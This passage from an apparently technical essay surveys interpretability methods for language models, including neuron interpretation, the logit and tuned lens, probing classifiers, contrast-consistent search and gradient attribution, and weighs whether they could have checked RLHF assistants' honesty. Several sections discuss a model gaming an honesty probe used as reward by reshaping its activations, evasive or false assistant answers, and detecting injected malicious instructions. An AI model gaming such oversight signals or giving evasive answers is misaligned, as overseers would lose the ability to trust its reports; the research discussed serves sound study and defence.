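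The sentiment unit also affected what the network wrote. When Radford and colleagues fixed it at its positive extreme, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative extreme it mostly produced complaints. If InstructGPT had contained a comparable unit for honesty, OpenAI could have measured it at every checkpoint. But Radford's network was trained only on product reviews, where sentiment is unusually central.

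*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) showed that interpreting a neuron from the sentences that most activate it can be misleading. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated BERT's neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of bags and pockets. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have been confident in an incomplete account of the neuron.

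The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of neurons, but also for 82% of randomly chosen directions in the activation space. They both found one in only 14% of the random groups of sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the far end of almost any direction will hold a cluster that looks meaningful.

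These "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not neurons inside an MLP layer. They were a hard case for the method because the coordinates of the residual stream have no natural meaning. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that MLP neurons tied to one next word may behave more consistently, though the illusion could still occur. Superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons, also makes other MLP neurons hard to interpret.

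The obvious text for OpenAI to use would have been its customers' prompts. A pattern found there might have reflected what those customers asked about and failed to hold for ChatGPT's much broader audience. Checking several collections of text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended, would have reduced this risk.

### The logit lens

In August 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, a way to see what a transformer would predict if it stopped early. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, the unembedding can take a middle layer's vector as well as the final one. The method takes the vector *h* after layer ℓ, applies the model's usual final normalization, multiplies by the unembedding matrix *W_U* and converts the scores to probabilities:

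$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

An invented model has a two-number residual stream, a vocabulary of three tokens and no normalization. The prompt is "The capital of France is". The unembedding vectors are (2, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "London" and (0, 2) for "Paris". A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the residual stream vector, so with a middle-layer vector of (1, 0.5), "the" scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2. Later layers then change the vector to (0.5, 2).

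| Token | Score, middle layer | Probability | Score, final layer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 62.9% | 1 | 4.2% |
| London | 0.5 | 14.0% | 2 | 11.4% |
| Paris | 1 | 23.1% | 4 | 84.4% |

Halfway through its layers, the model predicts a common word that would fit the grammar, and the later layers supply the fact. The logit lens showed a similar progression in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 predecessor to GPT-3. When the text ended with "GPT-3, an aut", earlier layers predicted "autoreceptor" and later ones predicted the correct term, "autoregressive".

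The lens was much less reliable on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on BLOOM and a small OPT model, both openly available, its top guess in more than half the layers was often just the input token. It also systematically favored some words over others. These failures arise because middle layers may represent information in a different format from the one the unembedding expects. Their tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer, a matrix *A* and a vector *b*:

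$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

They trained *A* and *b* to reproduce the model's own final predictions and left the model unchanged. Training took less than an hour on one eight-processor machine, and the results were more accurate than those of the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. The paper appeared in March 2023, the month Anthropic released Claude, so developers of the first RLHF products had access only to the uncorrected logit lens, not this version.

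Even a well-calibrated lens has limits. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token (*PatchLens*, 2026).

### From a reading to a decision

The logit lens would have been most useful for testing checkpoints, because it offers a way to look for answers that a model encodes but does not give. Belrose and colleagues gave several models prompts containing wrongly labeled examples. In three of the models, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer, so they had computed better answers than they gave. This test works when the answer is a single token from a short list. InstructGPT's reply about the pumpkin was several sentences long, and no single token in it represented the true answer.

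Another possibility was to filter prompts at run time. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to read a 12-billion-parameter model's predictions at each layer, and used those predictions to detect prompts with a malicious instruction added. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But Anthropic's earlier method, the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, did about as well overall. The tuned lens clearly beat it on one task and lost to it on two.

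An engineer could not have learned from any of these readings how to change the training. An attention map shows where a head attended on one input, but not which training examples produced the pattern or which comparisons would correct it. Adding the map to the reward, for instance by penalizing attention to a suspicious word, could also have failed. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already trained networks to change their attention maps while making nearly the same predictions.

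## Probing: training classifiers on a model's activations

In probing, a researcher first chooses a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and then tests whether a simple classifier can predict it from the network's activations. Attention maps and the logit lens instead display part of what the network computes, which a person must then interpret.

### How a probe works

The researcher collects text with known labels and runs it through the model without changing the model's weights. At one chosen layer, she records the activation vector *h* for each word. She then trains a classifier, the probe, on most of these vectors and tests it on the rest. A linear probe has the form:

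$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Each row of the matrix *A* is a direction in activation space for one label, and the vector *b* adjusts for how common each label is. Suppose the activations have only two numbers, the row for "noun" is (1, 0), the row for "verb" is (0, 1), and *b* is zero. A word with activations (3, 1) scores 3 as a noun and 1 as a verb, so the probe gives "noun" a probability of 88%.

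Training a probe changes only *A* and *b*. A probe that sorts vectors of 1,024 numbers into 45 parts of speech has about 46,000 adjustable weights, compared with 6 billion in OpenAI's reward model. Researchers had been training probes on language models' vectors since about 2015, so neither compute nor timing would have kept OpenAI from using them on InstructGPT.

### Grammar inside BERT

A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" on "barked", so "the" is two links from "barked". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT's activations encode the whole tree as distances. They looked for a matrix *B* that makes the squared distance between two words' transformed vectors equal the number of links between them:

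$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^T\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

They fitted *B* on annotated newspaper text. For each new sentence, they joined the words into the tree with the smallest total distance and counted how many of its links were correct. They also ran the test on ELMo, a recurrent language model.

| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
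| Untrained recurrent layer on ELMo's word vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

*B* could compress the vectors to between 64 and 128 numbers before accuracy fell, so the tree takes up a small part of the 1,024-dimensional space.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked at which layers different kinds of linguistic information become available. For each of eight labeling tasks they trained a series of probes on the 24-layer BERT-large, giving each probe one more layer to read than the one before. The gain from layer ℓ is the rise in score when the probe can read it, and averaging the layer numbers, weighted by their gains, gives the "expected layer" for the task:

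$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad \bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

If a probe's score rose by 6 points at layer 2 and by 2 points at layer 10, the expected layer would be 4, the average of the two layers weighted by those gains. Parts of speech had the earliest expected layer, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7. Probes that could weigh all layers at once relied mostly on layers 9 to 20, probably because shallow cues are enough for easy cases but hard ones need more processing.

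Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on BERT's early layers labeled Toronto as a place. In later layers, after probes had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", they labeled it as an organization, the sports team. An engineer could use results like these to choose which layer to read. But Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it.

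### Does the probe find the property or learn it?

A word's activation vector usually identifies the word. A large enough probe can therefore memorize that "dog" is a noun even if the network has computed nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this goes on. For every word in the vocabulary they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it fixed, so "dog" might carry tag 17 wherever it appeared. A language model has no reason to encode these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

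$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

These are their results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the meaningless one. Even a linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network, so high accuracy was weak evidence of what a network had learned. Comparing layers by accuracy was also misleading. ELMo's second layer scored 96.6%, slightly lower than its first, but had higher selectivity (31.4), which suggests that probes on the first layer relied more on recognizing words.

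Control tasks are an imperfect measure of a probe's capacity to memorize, because the score also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell sharply when a randomly initialized model replaced the trained one. Another test replaces the words instead of the labels. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, one syntactic probe's average score fell by 15.4 points on grammatical sentences made of nonsense words, so part of its success had come from the words' meanings.

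Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed to measure effort as well as accuracy. Imagine that two people have the same activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. An accurate probe shortens the message, but the sender has to transmit the probe too:

$$L = L(\text{probe}) - \sum_{i}\log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

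Sending a label takes one bit if the probe gives it a probability of 50%, and about 0.014 bits if the probability is 99%. On ELMo's first layer, a nonlinear probe was 97.5% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones. The message lengths differed much more, at 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Sending either set without a probe would take more than 5,000 kilobits. A second way of computing the length, which retrains the probe on growing portions of the data, gave 96 and 515 kilobits. Unlike accuracy, message length led to the same conclusions under ten different probe settings.

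### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Description length measures how easily a probe can extract a property, but the model itself may ignore that property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's activations and measured the effect on its predictions. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and continued until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the commonest label. For a single direction *w*, the deletion is:

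$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

Deleting direction *w* = (1, 0) from *h* = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), and after this deletion a probe that reads direction *w* gets zero for every word. Deleting any direction might harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's input included the target words in this experiment, and it predicted about 94% of them correctly before any deletion.

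| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Beginning of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT relied heavily on parts of speech. A probe could also identify the beginnings of phrases, with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing would achieve, but deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy when the words were visible. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the same deletion lowered its accuracy only from 57.7% to 56.9%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much BERT relied on the property. The deletions removed only information that a linear probe can read in the last layer, and BERT may have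 used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

By 2021 researchers broadly agreed on what these experiments could support. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) concluded that researchers can use probes to compare how easily a property can be extracted from different activations, but that showing a model uses the property requires an intervention, such as deleting it. Probes also find only properties that someone has thought to label. Belinkov knew of few cases where probing had led to better models. In one, researchers sped up a question-answering model by having its lower layers process the question and the passage separately, because probing had found that lower layers handle local information. None of his examples involved making a model more honest or less harmful.

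### What a model represents as true

To help with honesty, a probe would have to detect facts about the world rather than grammar. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested two transformers, BART and T5, on texts that describe a changing situation. One set listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The other came from text adventure games in which players open chests and pick up keys. They fine-tuned each model to continue these texts, froze it, and trained linear probes to read each object's final state.

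The probe on T5 described 96.9% of the game objects entirely correctly, but it recovered the complete game state only 53.8% of the time. Assuming that nothing had changed would have been right 9.7% of the time. The probe did worse on beakers, getting 75.5% of individual beakers right but only 14.3% of complete states.

The researchers also tested whether the models used this information. They wrote two texts with the same starting point, one in which the first beaker was emptied and one in which the second was. They then copied the vectors for the second beaker from one text into the other, which should make the model act as if both were empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unaltered texts. The experiment did not show whether a model's mistakes come from a wrong internal state or from a failure to use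 a correct one, and the same is unclear for InstructGPT's evasive answer about the pumpkin. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports contrary results from an evaluation that used the models' predictions instead of probes.

In October 2022, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, found a much more accurate internal state in a much smaller model. They trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million random games of the board game Othello, written as lists of moves. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, but only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves. Probes then tried to read whether each square was empty, black or white:

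| Probe | Lowest error, untrained network | Lowest error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, so the probe itself was not simply computing the board from the moves. The team then altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors per position fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

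The failure of the linear probes was less informative than it looked, because *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports linear representations in the same network. A laboratory that had tried one kind of linear probe for honesty in 2022 and found nothing would not have known whether the information was absent or the probe had been trained to predict the wrong labels. Othello also has exact rules that determine the correct label for every square, while most questions to an assistant have no such rules.

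### Self-knowledge and truth without labels

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The models had up to 52 billion parameters and the same design as the assistants of Bai and colleagues. For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and recorded the share that were correct. They then added a small output layer and fine-tuned the entire model to predict that share from the question alone. They called the prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". Because the fine-tuning changed the model itself, this was not a probe in the strict sense, and its success does not show that the original activations already held the information in a readable form.

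The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model can usually answer from those it usually cannot.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

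The predictor worked well on familiar kinds of question but much less well on some unfamiliar ones, which matters for an assistant because its users ask all kinds of questions. It may also have learned which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that each was only somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's. They trained P(IK) on pure language models. Their one brief experiment with RLHF models tested the probabilities those models gave to multiple-choice answers, which were poorly calibrated until the team adjusted a single setting.

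Both world-state probes and P(IK) need correct answers for training. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that does not, contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and records the model's activations for both. Because the two cannot both be true, the method looks for a direction that gives them probabilities *p⁺* and *p⁻* adding up to one. A second term in the loss rules out the trivial solution of giving everything 50%:

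$$\text{loss} = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The method first removes the difference in activations that comes from the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 then give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This was the period's most direct attempt to read what a model represents as true without relying on the judgment of people, whom RLHF may teach a model to flatter. But other properties also switch between the two statements, such as whether a person quoted in the prompt would agree, and the loss cannot distinguish these from truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly objects that once the "Yes"/"No" difference is removed, the most prominent remaining feature need not be knowledge.

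| Method | Published | InstructGPT on the API (January 2022) | ChatGPT (November 2022) | First Claude (trained by summer 2022, released March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes with controls, amnesic probing | 2019–2020 | Before | Before | Before training |
| World-state probes on BART and T5 | June 2021 | Before | Before | Before training |
| P(IK) | July 2022 | After | Before | Around the end of training |
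| Othello-GPT | October 2022 | After | Before | After training, before release |
| Contrast-consistent search | December 2022 | After | After | After training, before release |

### Filtering, testing and rewarding with a probe

Throughout the period, a linear probe was a practical run-time filter that needed little compute. One version of Anthropic's activation filter was already such a probe, and laboratories used probes similarly in production in 2025 and 2026. The main objections to probing matter less for a filter, because it only has to keep working on new requests, whether or not it explains anything or shows that the model uses the property. P(IK) would have needed more compute to run, because fine-tuning changed the whole model. Anthropic would have had to run a second 52-billion-parameter network alongside the assistant or train a new version of P(IK) with the assistant's weights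 frozen.

Testing checkpoints would have been harder, although it matched the comparisons that Belinkov considered sound. OpenAI could have collected statements known to be true or false, trained a linear probe on each checkpoint's activations and compared the results with the model's answers. If the probe classified "the pumpkin breaks apart" as true while the model said that nobody could know, the reward was more likely at fault than missing knowledge. The team would have needed control tasks to rule out memorization and a deletion test to show that the model used the information the probe had found. All of these methods existed by 2020, but researchers had demonstrated them mainly on grammar, in models with at most a few hundred million parameters. A release decision would have required evidence that they worked for truth in a model with 175 billion.

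Using a probe as a reward signal carries a different risk. Suppose that a laboratory added the probe's estimate of honesty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the reward model's score:

$$r_\theta(x,y) + \lambda\,p_{\text{honest}}\big(h(x,y)\big)$$

If a probe's honesty score is added to the reward, training can raise that score by making the model more honest, or by changing its activations so that the probe classifies them as honest. The KL penalty would not prevent the second outcome, because it restricts changes in the model's output probabilities, not its activations. The same information can also be spread across many directions in the activations. To remove information about detailed parts of speech from BERT, Elazar and colleagues had to train 13 probes in succession and delete 585 of the 768 dimensions. A model trained against only the first probe could have kept that information in directions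 the probe did not use.

None of these studies trained an assistant against a probe, but researchers had tried something similar on smaller networks. In adversarial training, a network learns to make a classifier fail at reading a property from its activations. Elazar and colleagues rejected this technique for their own experiment, partly because a 2018 study by Elazar and Goldberg had found that it leaves some of the information in place. PPO would put less direct pressure on the activations, because it adjusts the probability of responses. A laboratory could reduce the risk further by having the probe read a frozen copy of the model, whose activations training cannot change. The assistant could still learn to write text that the probe scores too highly, as it can with an ordinary reward model. With or without the frozen copy, a high score from that probe after training would not be independent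 evidence of honesty, so the laboratory would need a different test for its checkpoints.

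## Attribution: gradient saliency and related scores for text models

Feature attribution scores each input word by how much it contributed to a model's output. It suits reward models, whose output is a single number. A good attribution method would have ranked the words that raised the reward score of Anthropic's false answer about presidential electors.

### From gradients to integrated gradients

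A transformer computes its output *F* from the vectors of its input tokens. The gradient of *F* with respect to a token's vector *x_i* measures how quickly the output would change if each number in the vector changed slightly. A computer obtains it with one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to adjust weights. Researchers then reduce the gradient to one number per token. They either take its length or multiply it by the token's own vector:

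$$S_{\text{length}}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i}F(x)\rVert, \qquad S_{\text{grad}\times\text{input}}(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}F(x)\cdot x_i$$

The gradient's length is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. Gradient times input has a sign, and in a linear model it equals each feature's contribution. In a neural network, both measures can fail where the output has levelled off, because the gradient there is close to zero even if the word mattered.

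Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method needs a baseline *x′*, an input that represents the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

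A token's attribution is the sum over all the numbers in its vector. The attributions of all the tokens add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Suppose a classifier scores how negative a two-word review is by adding a value for each word and capping the total at 1, so *F* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂). If "dull" has the value 1 and "awful" has the value 3, the review "dull, awful" has an uncapped sum of 4 and scores 1. A small change to either value does not change the score, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero for each word.

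For integrated gradients, let the baseline be (0, 0), which scores 0. At a fraction α of the way to the real input, the values are (α, 3α) and their sum is 4α. Until α reaches 0.25, the sum is below the cap and both gradients are 1. After that, both are 0. The integral is therefore 0.25 for each word:

$$\text{IG}_{\text{dull}} = 1 \times 0.25 = 0.25, \qquad \text{IG}_{\text{awful}} = 3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$$

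The two attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires. In practice, implementations approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Ten points would give 0.2 and 0.6 here, which add up to only 0.8, so ten are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value.

### Removing words instead

Perturbation methods change the input and record what happens to the output, so they don't need gradients. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one word at a time. In the toy review, either word alone is enough to reach the cap, so removing one leaves the score at 1, and both words get an attribution of zero. The same could happen with a long answer that sounds confident in ten different places.

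SHAP, introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a payoff among players. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the words could be added. If "dull" and "awful" each raise the score by 1 when added first and by nothing when added second, each gets 0.5. A 20-word sentence has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so software has to estimate the average.

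LIME, introduced in 2016, masks random subsets of the words in a text, records the model's score for each version, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the words left unmasked. It gives more weight to versions close to the original text.

| Method | "Dull" | "Awful" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.25 | 0.75 |
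| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, all four versions weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These results differ because each method defines "contribution" differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with a list of properties that they argued any attribution method should have, but conceded that preferring it to the Shapley value in one such case was "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and they offer new sets of properties that only this method satisfies. Such proofs narrow the choice of formula, but they can't show that the resulting ranking would help an engineer find a fault.

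### What is awkward about text

A gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in a word's vector, but a vector slightly different from that of "dull" usually doesn't correspond to any word. Most points on the path used by integrated gradients therefore don't represent text either. Removing words causes a similar problem, since the remaining fragment may be unlike anything in the training data and the score may change for that reason alone.

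The baseline is also harder to choose for text than for images, where a black picture is a natural choice. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros, which is not a valid input, arguing that unimportant words tend to have small vectors. Other researchers have used an average word vector, or the tokens for padding, masked words or unknown words. The choice can determine the result. For example, if the toy classifier's baseline token had the value 1, two baseline tokens would already reach the cap, and both words would get an attribution of zero.

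Language models add another difficulty, because a 200-token reply involves 200 predictions, each selecting from tens of thousands of tokens. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave the example of the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Standard methods usually give the highest score to the token just before the prediction, which here is "from". That word helps explain why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying".

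Yin and Neubig therefore explained the choice between two tokens. They took the gradient of the difference between the score *q* of the predicted token *y_t* and that of an alternative *y_f*, called the foil:

$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

They then reduced this gradient to one number per token in the usual ways, and made a contrastive version of leave-one-out. The word "dog" pushed the prediction toward "barking" when the foil was "crying", and "stop" did so when the foil was "walking".

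They tested the method on sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word should matter. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, the choice between "herself" and "himself" depends on "Katherine". The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the relevant word for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. This score is 1 if the relevant word always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

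| Method | Pronoun gender: standard | Pronoun gender: contrastive | Determiner and next noun: standard | Determiner and next noun: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.478 | 0.809 | 0.598 | 0.406 |
| Gradient times input | 0.468 | 0.791 | 0.983 | 0.603 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.764 | 0.964 | 0.604 | 0.363 |
| Random scores | 0.718 | – | 0.449 | – |

The contrastive versions did better on average, but not in every case. When the relevant word comes immediately before the prediction, as a determiner often does, a method that favors the previous token will pick the right word anyway. The contrastive versions helped most when the relevant word was further back.

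The method could also explain some errors. When GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, the influential words often included a gender-neutral name or a pronoun referring to someone else. But the method requires someone to choose the foil, and one pair of tokens can't capture a fault that spans several sentences. A reward model avoids this problem because it gives each response one score.

### Tests of faithfulness

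Attribution methods can disagree sharply about the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared four of them on a BERT model's classification of a sentence from a film review. The gradient's length ranked "eastwood" highest, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. An engineer who suspected that the model was reacting to actors' names would not have known which method to trust. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, whether or not it looks sensible to a person.

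In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two minimum tests for attribution methods. In the first, they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the attribution maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that stays the same in either test can't explain what the original network learned.

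Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still recognize the bird in the maps because both methods multiply by the input, which keeps the input's outline visible.

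A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), reports that whether a method passes these checks depends on the data. Guided backpropagation also passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Both papers tested image models, so they established little about which method to use on text.

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify each answer. The inputs range from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens to medical articles averaging 4,761. Agreement with the human markings measures whether an explanation is plausible. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues compared the model's probability *m* for its original answer on the full text *x*, on the text without the highlighted words *r*, and on the highlighted words alone:

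$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a sufficiency score near zero. If removing the highlighted words lowers the probability from 90% to 30%, comprehensiveness is 0.6. Redundant evidence is a problem for these scores too. In the toy review, highlighting only "awful" gives a perfect sufficiency score of 0 but also the worst possible comprehensiveness score, which is 0 as well. In its deletion test on its moderation classifier, OpenAI looked for fragments that were sufficient in roughly this sense.

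Bastings and colleagues built test data in which they knew which tokens determined the label. They added invented tokens to copies of real film reviews and online comments, then relabeled the copies based only on those tokens. In the simplest case, a single token determined the label. In harder cases, the label depended on whether two tokens appeared together or on their order. Models trained on a mixture of the original and modified texts were almost 100% accurate on new modified examples, while models trained only on the original texts did no better than guessing. The first group therefore relied on the added tokens, and a faithful attribution method should rank those tokens highest.

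The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method placed at the top of its ranking. Each range covers three datasets and three kinds of shortcut.

| Method | BERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of its components | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
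| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked versions | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

(The integrated-gradients rows use the model's raw scores instead of its probabilities.)

On BERT, the only transformer in the test, the simplest method, which scores each token by the length of its gradient, worked best. Averaging the gradient's components instead made it perform badly. Integrated gradients with the recommended zero baseline did no better than gradient times input, even with 1,000 points along the path. The tests used two-way classification of English text and shortcuts consisting of particular words. Bastings and colleagues cautioned that models of other sizes might behave differently.

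The test appeared in November 2021, two months before InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's API. Earlier that year, there was a strong theoretical case for integrated gradients and little warning that the method could fail on a transformer. Researchers had also shown by 2018 that people can manipulate attributions, so a reassuring attribution map from an untrusted model was weak evidence.

### Attributions that entered training

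Attribution methods did influence the training of some text classifiers before 2022. Google researchers Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, worked on a small convolutional network, an older design, that rated the toxicity of Wikipedia comments. It gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 91.5% and "I am straight" 8.5%, and integrated gradients traced most of the difference to the word "gay". Liu and Avci added a penalty to the training loss for attributions *a_i* that differed from a target *t_i*:

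$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\sum_{i\in I}(a_i - t_i)^2$$

Here *I* is the set of identity words in the comment, and the target for each was zero. After training, the two sentences scored 14.1% and 14.4%. On sentences built from templates, the gaps between each identity word's false-positive rate and the overall rate, summed across the words, fell from 2.77 to 0.01. Accuracy on real comments rose slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%.

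Replacing every identity word with the same placeholder was simpler and removed the gap, but it lowered the F1 score on real comments from 0.728 to 0.607, whereas the penalty raised it to 0.752. The penalty increased training time from 1 minute to 30, or to 6 with a coarser approximation of the integral. It also made the classifier ignore identity words even when people used them as insults.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used word-importance scores to train BERT classifiers. They measured a word's importance by masking it and averaging the change in the classifier's score over many versions of the surrounding words generated by a language model. They then penalized the importance of 25 group names while training on posts from the social network Gab. They counted false positives on 12,500 New York Times articles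 that contained the same names and that they assumed were free of hate speech.

| Training method | F1 on Gab posts | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty | 69.5 | 16.8% |
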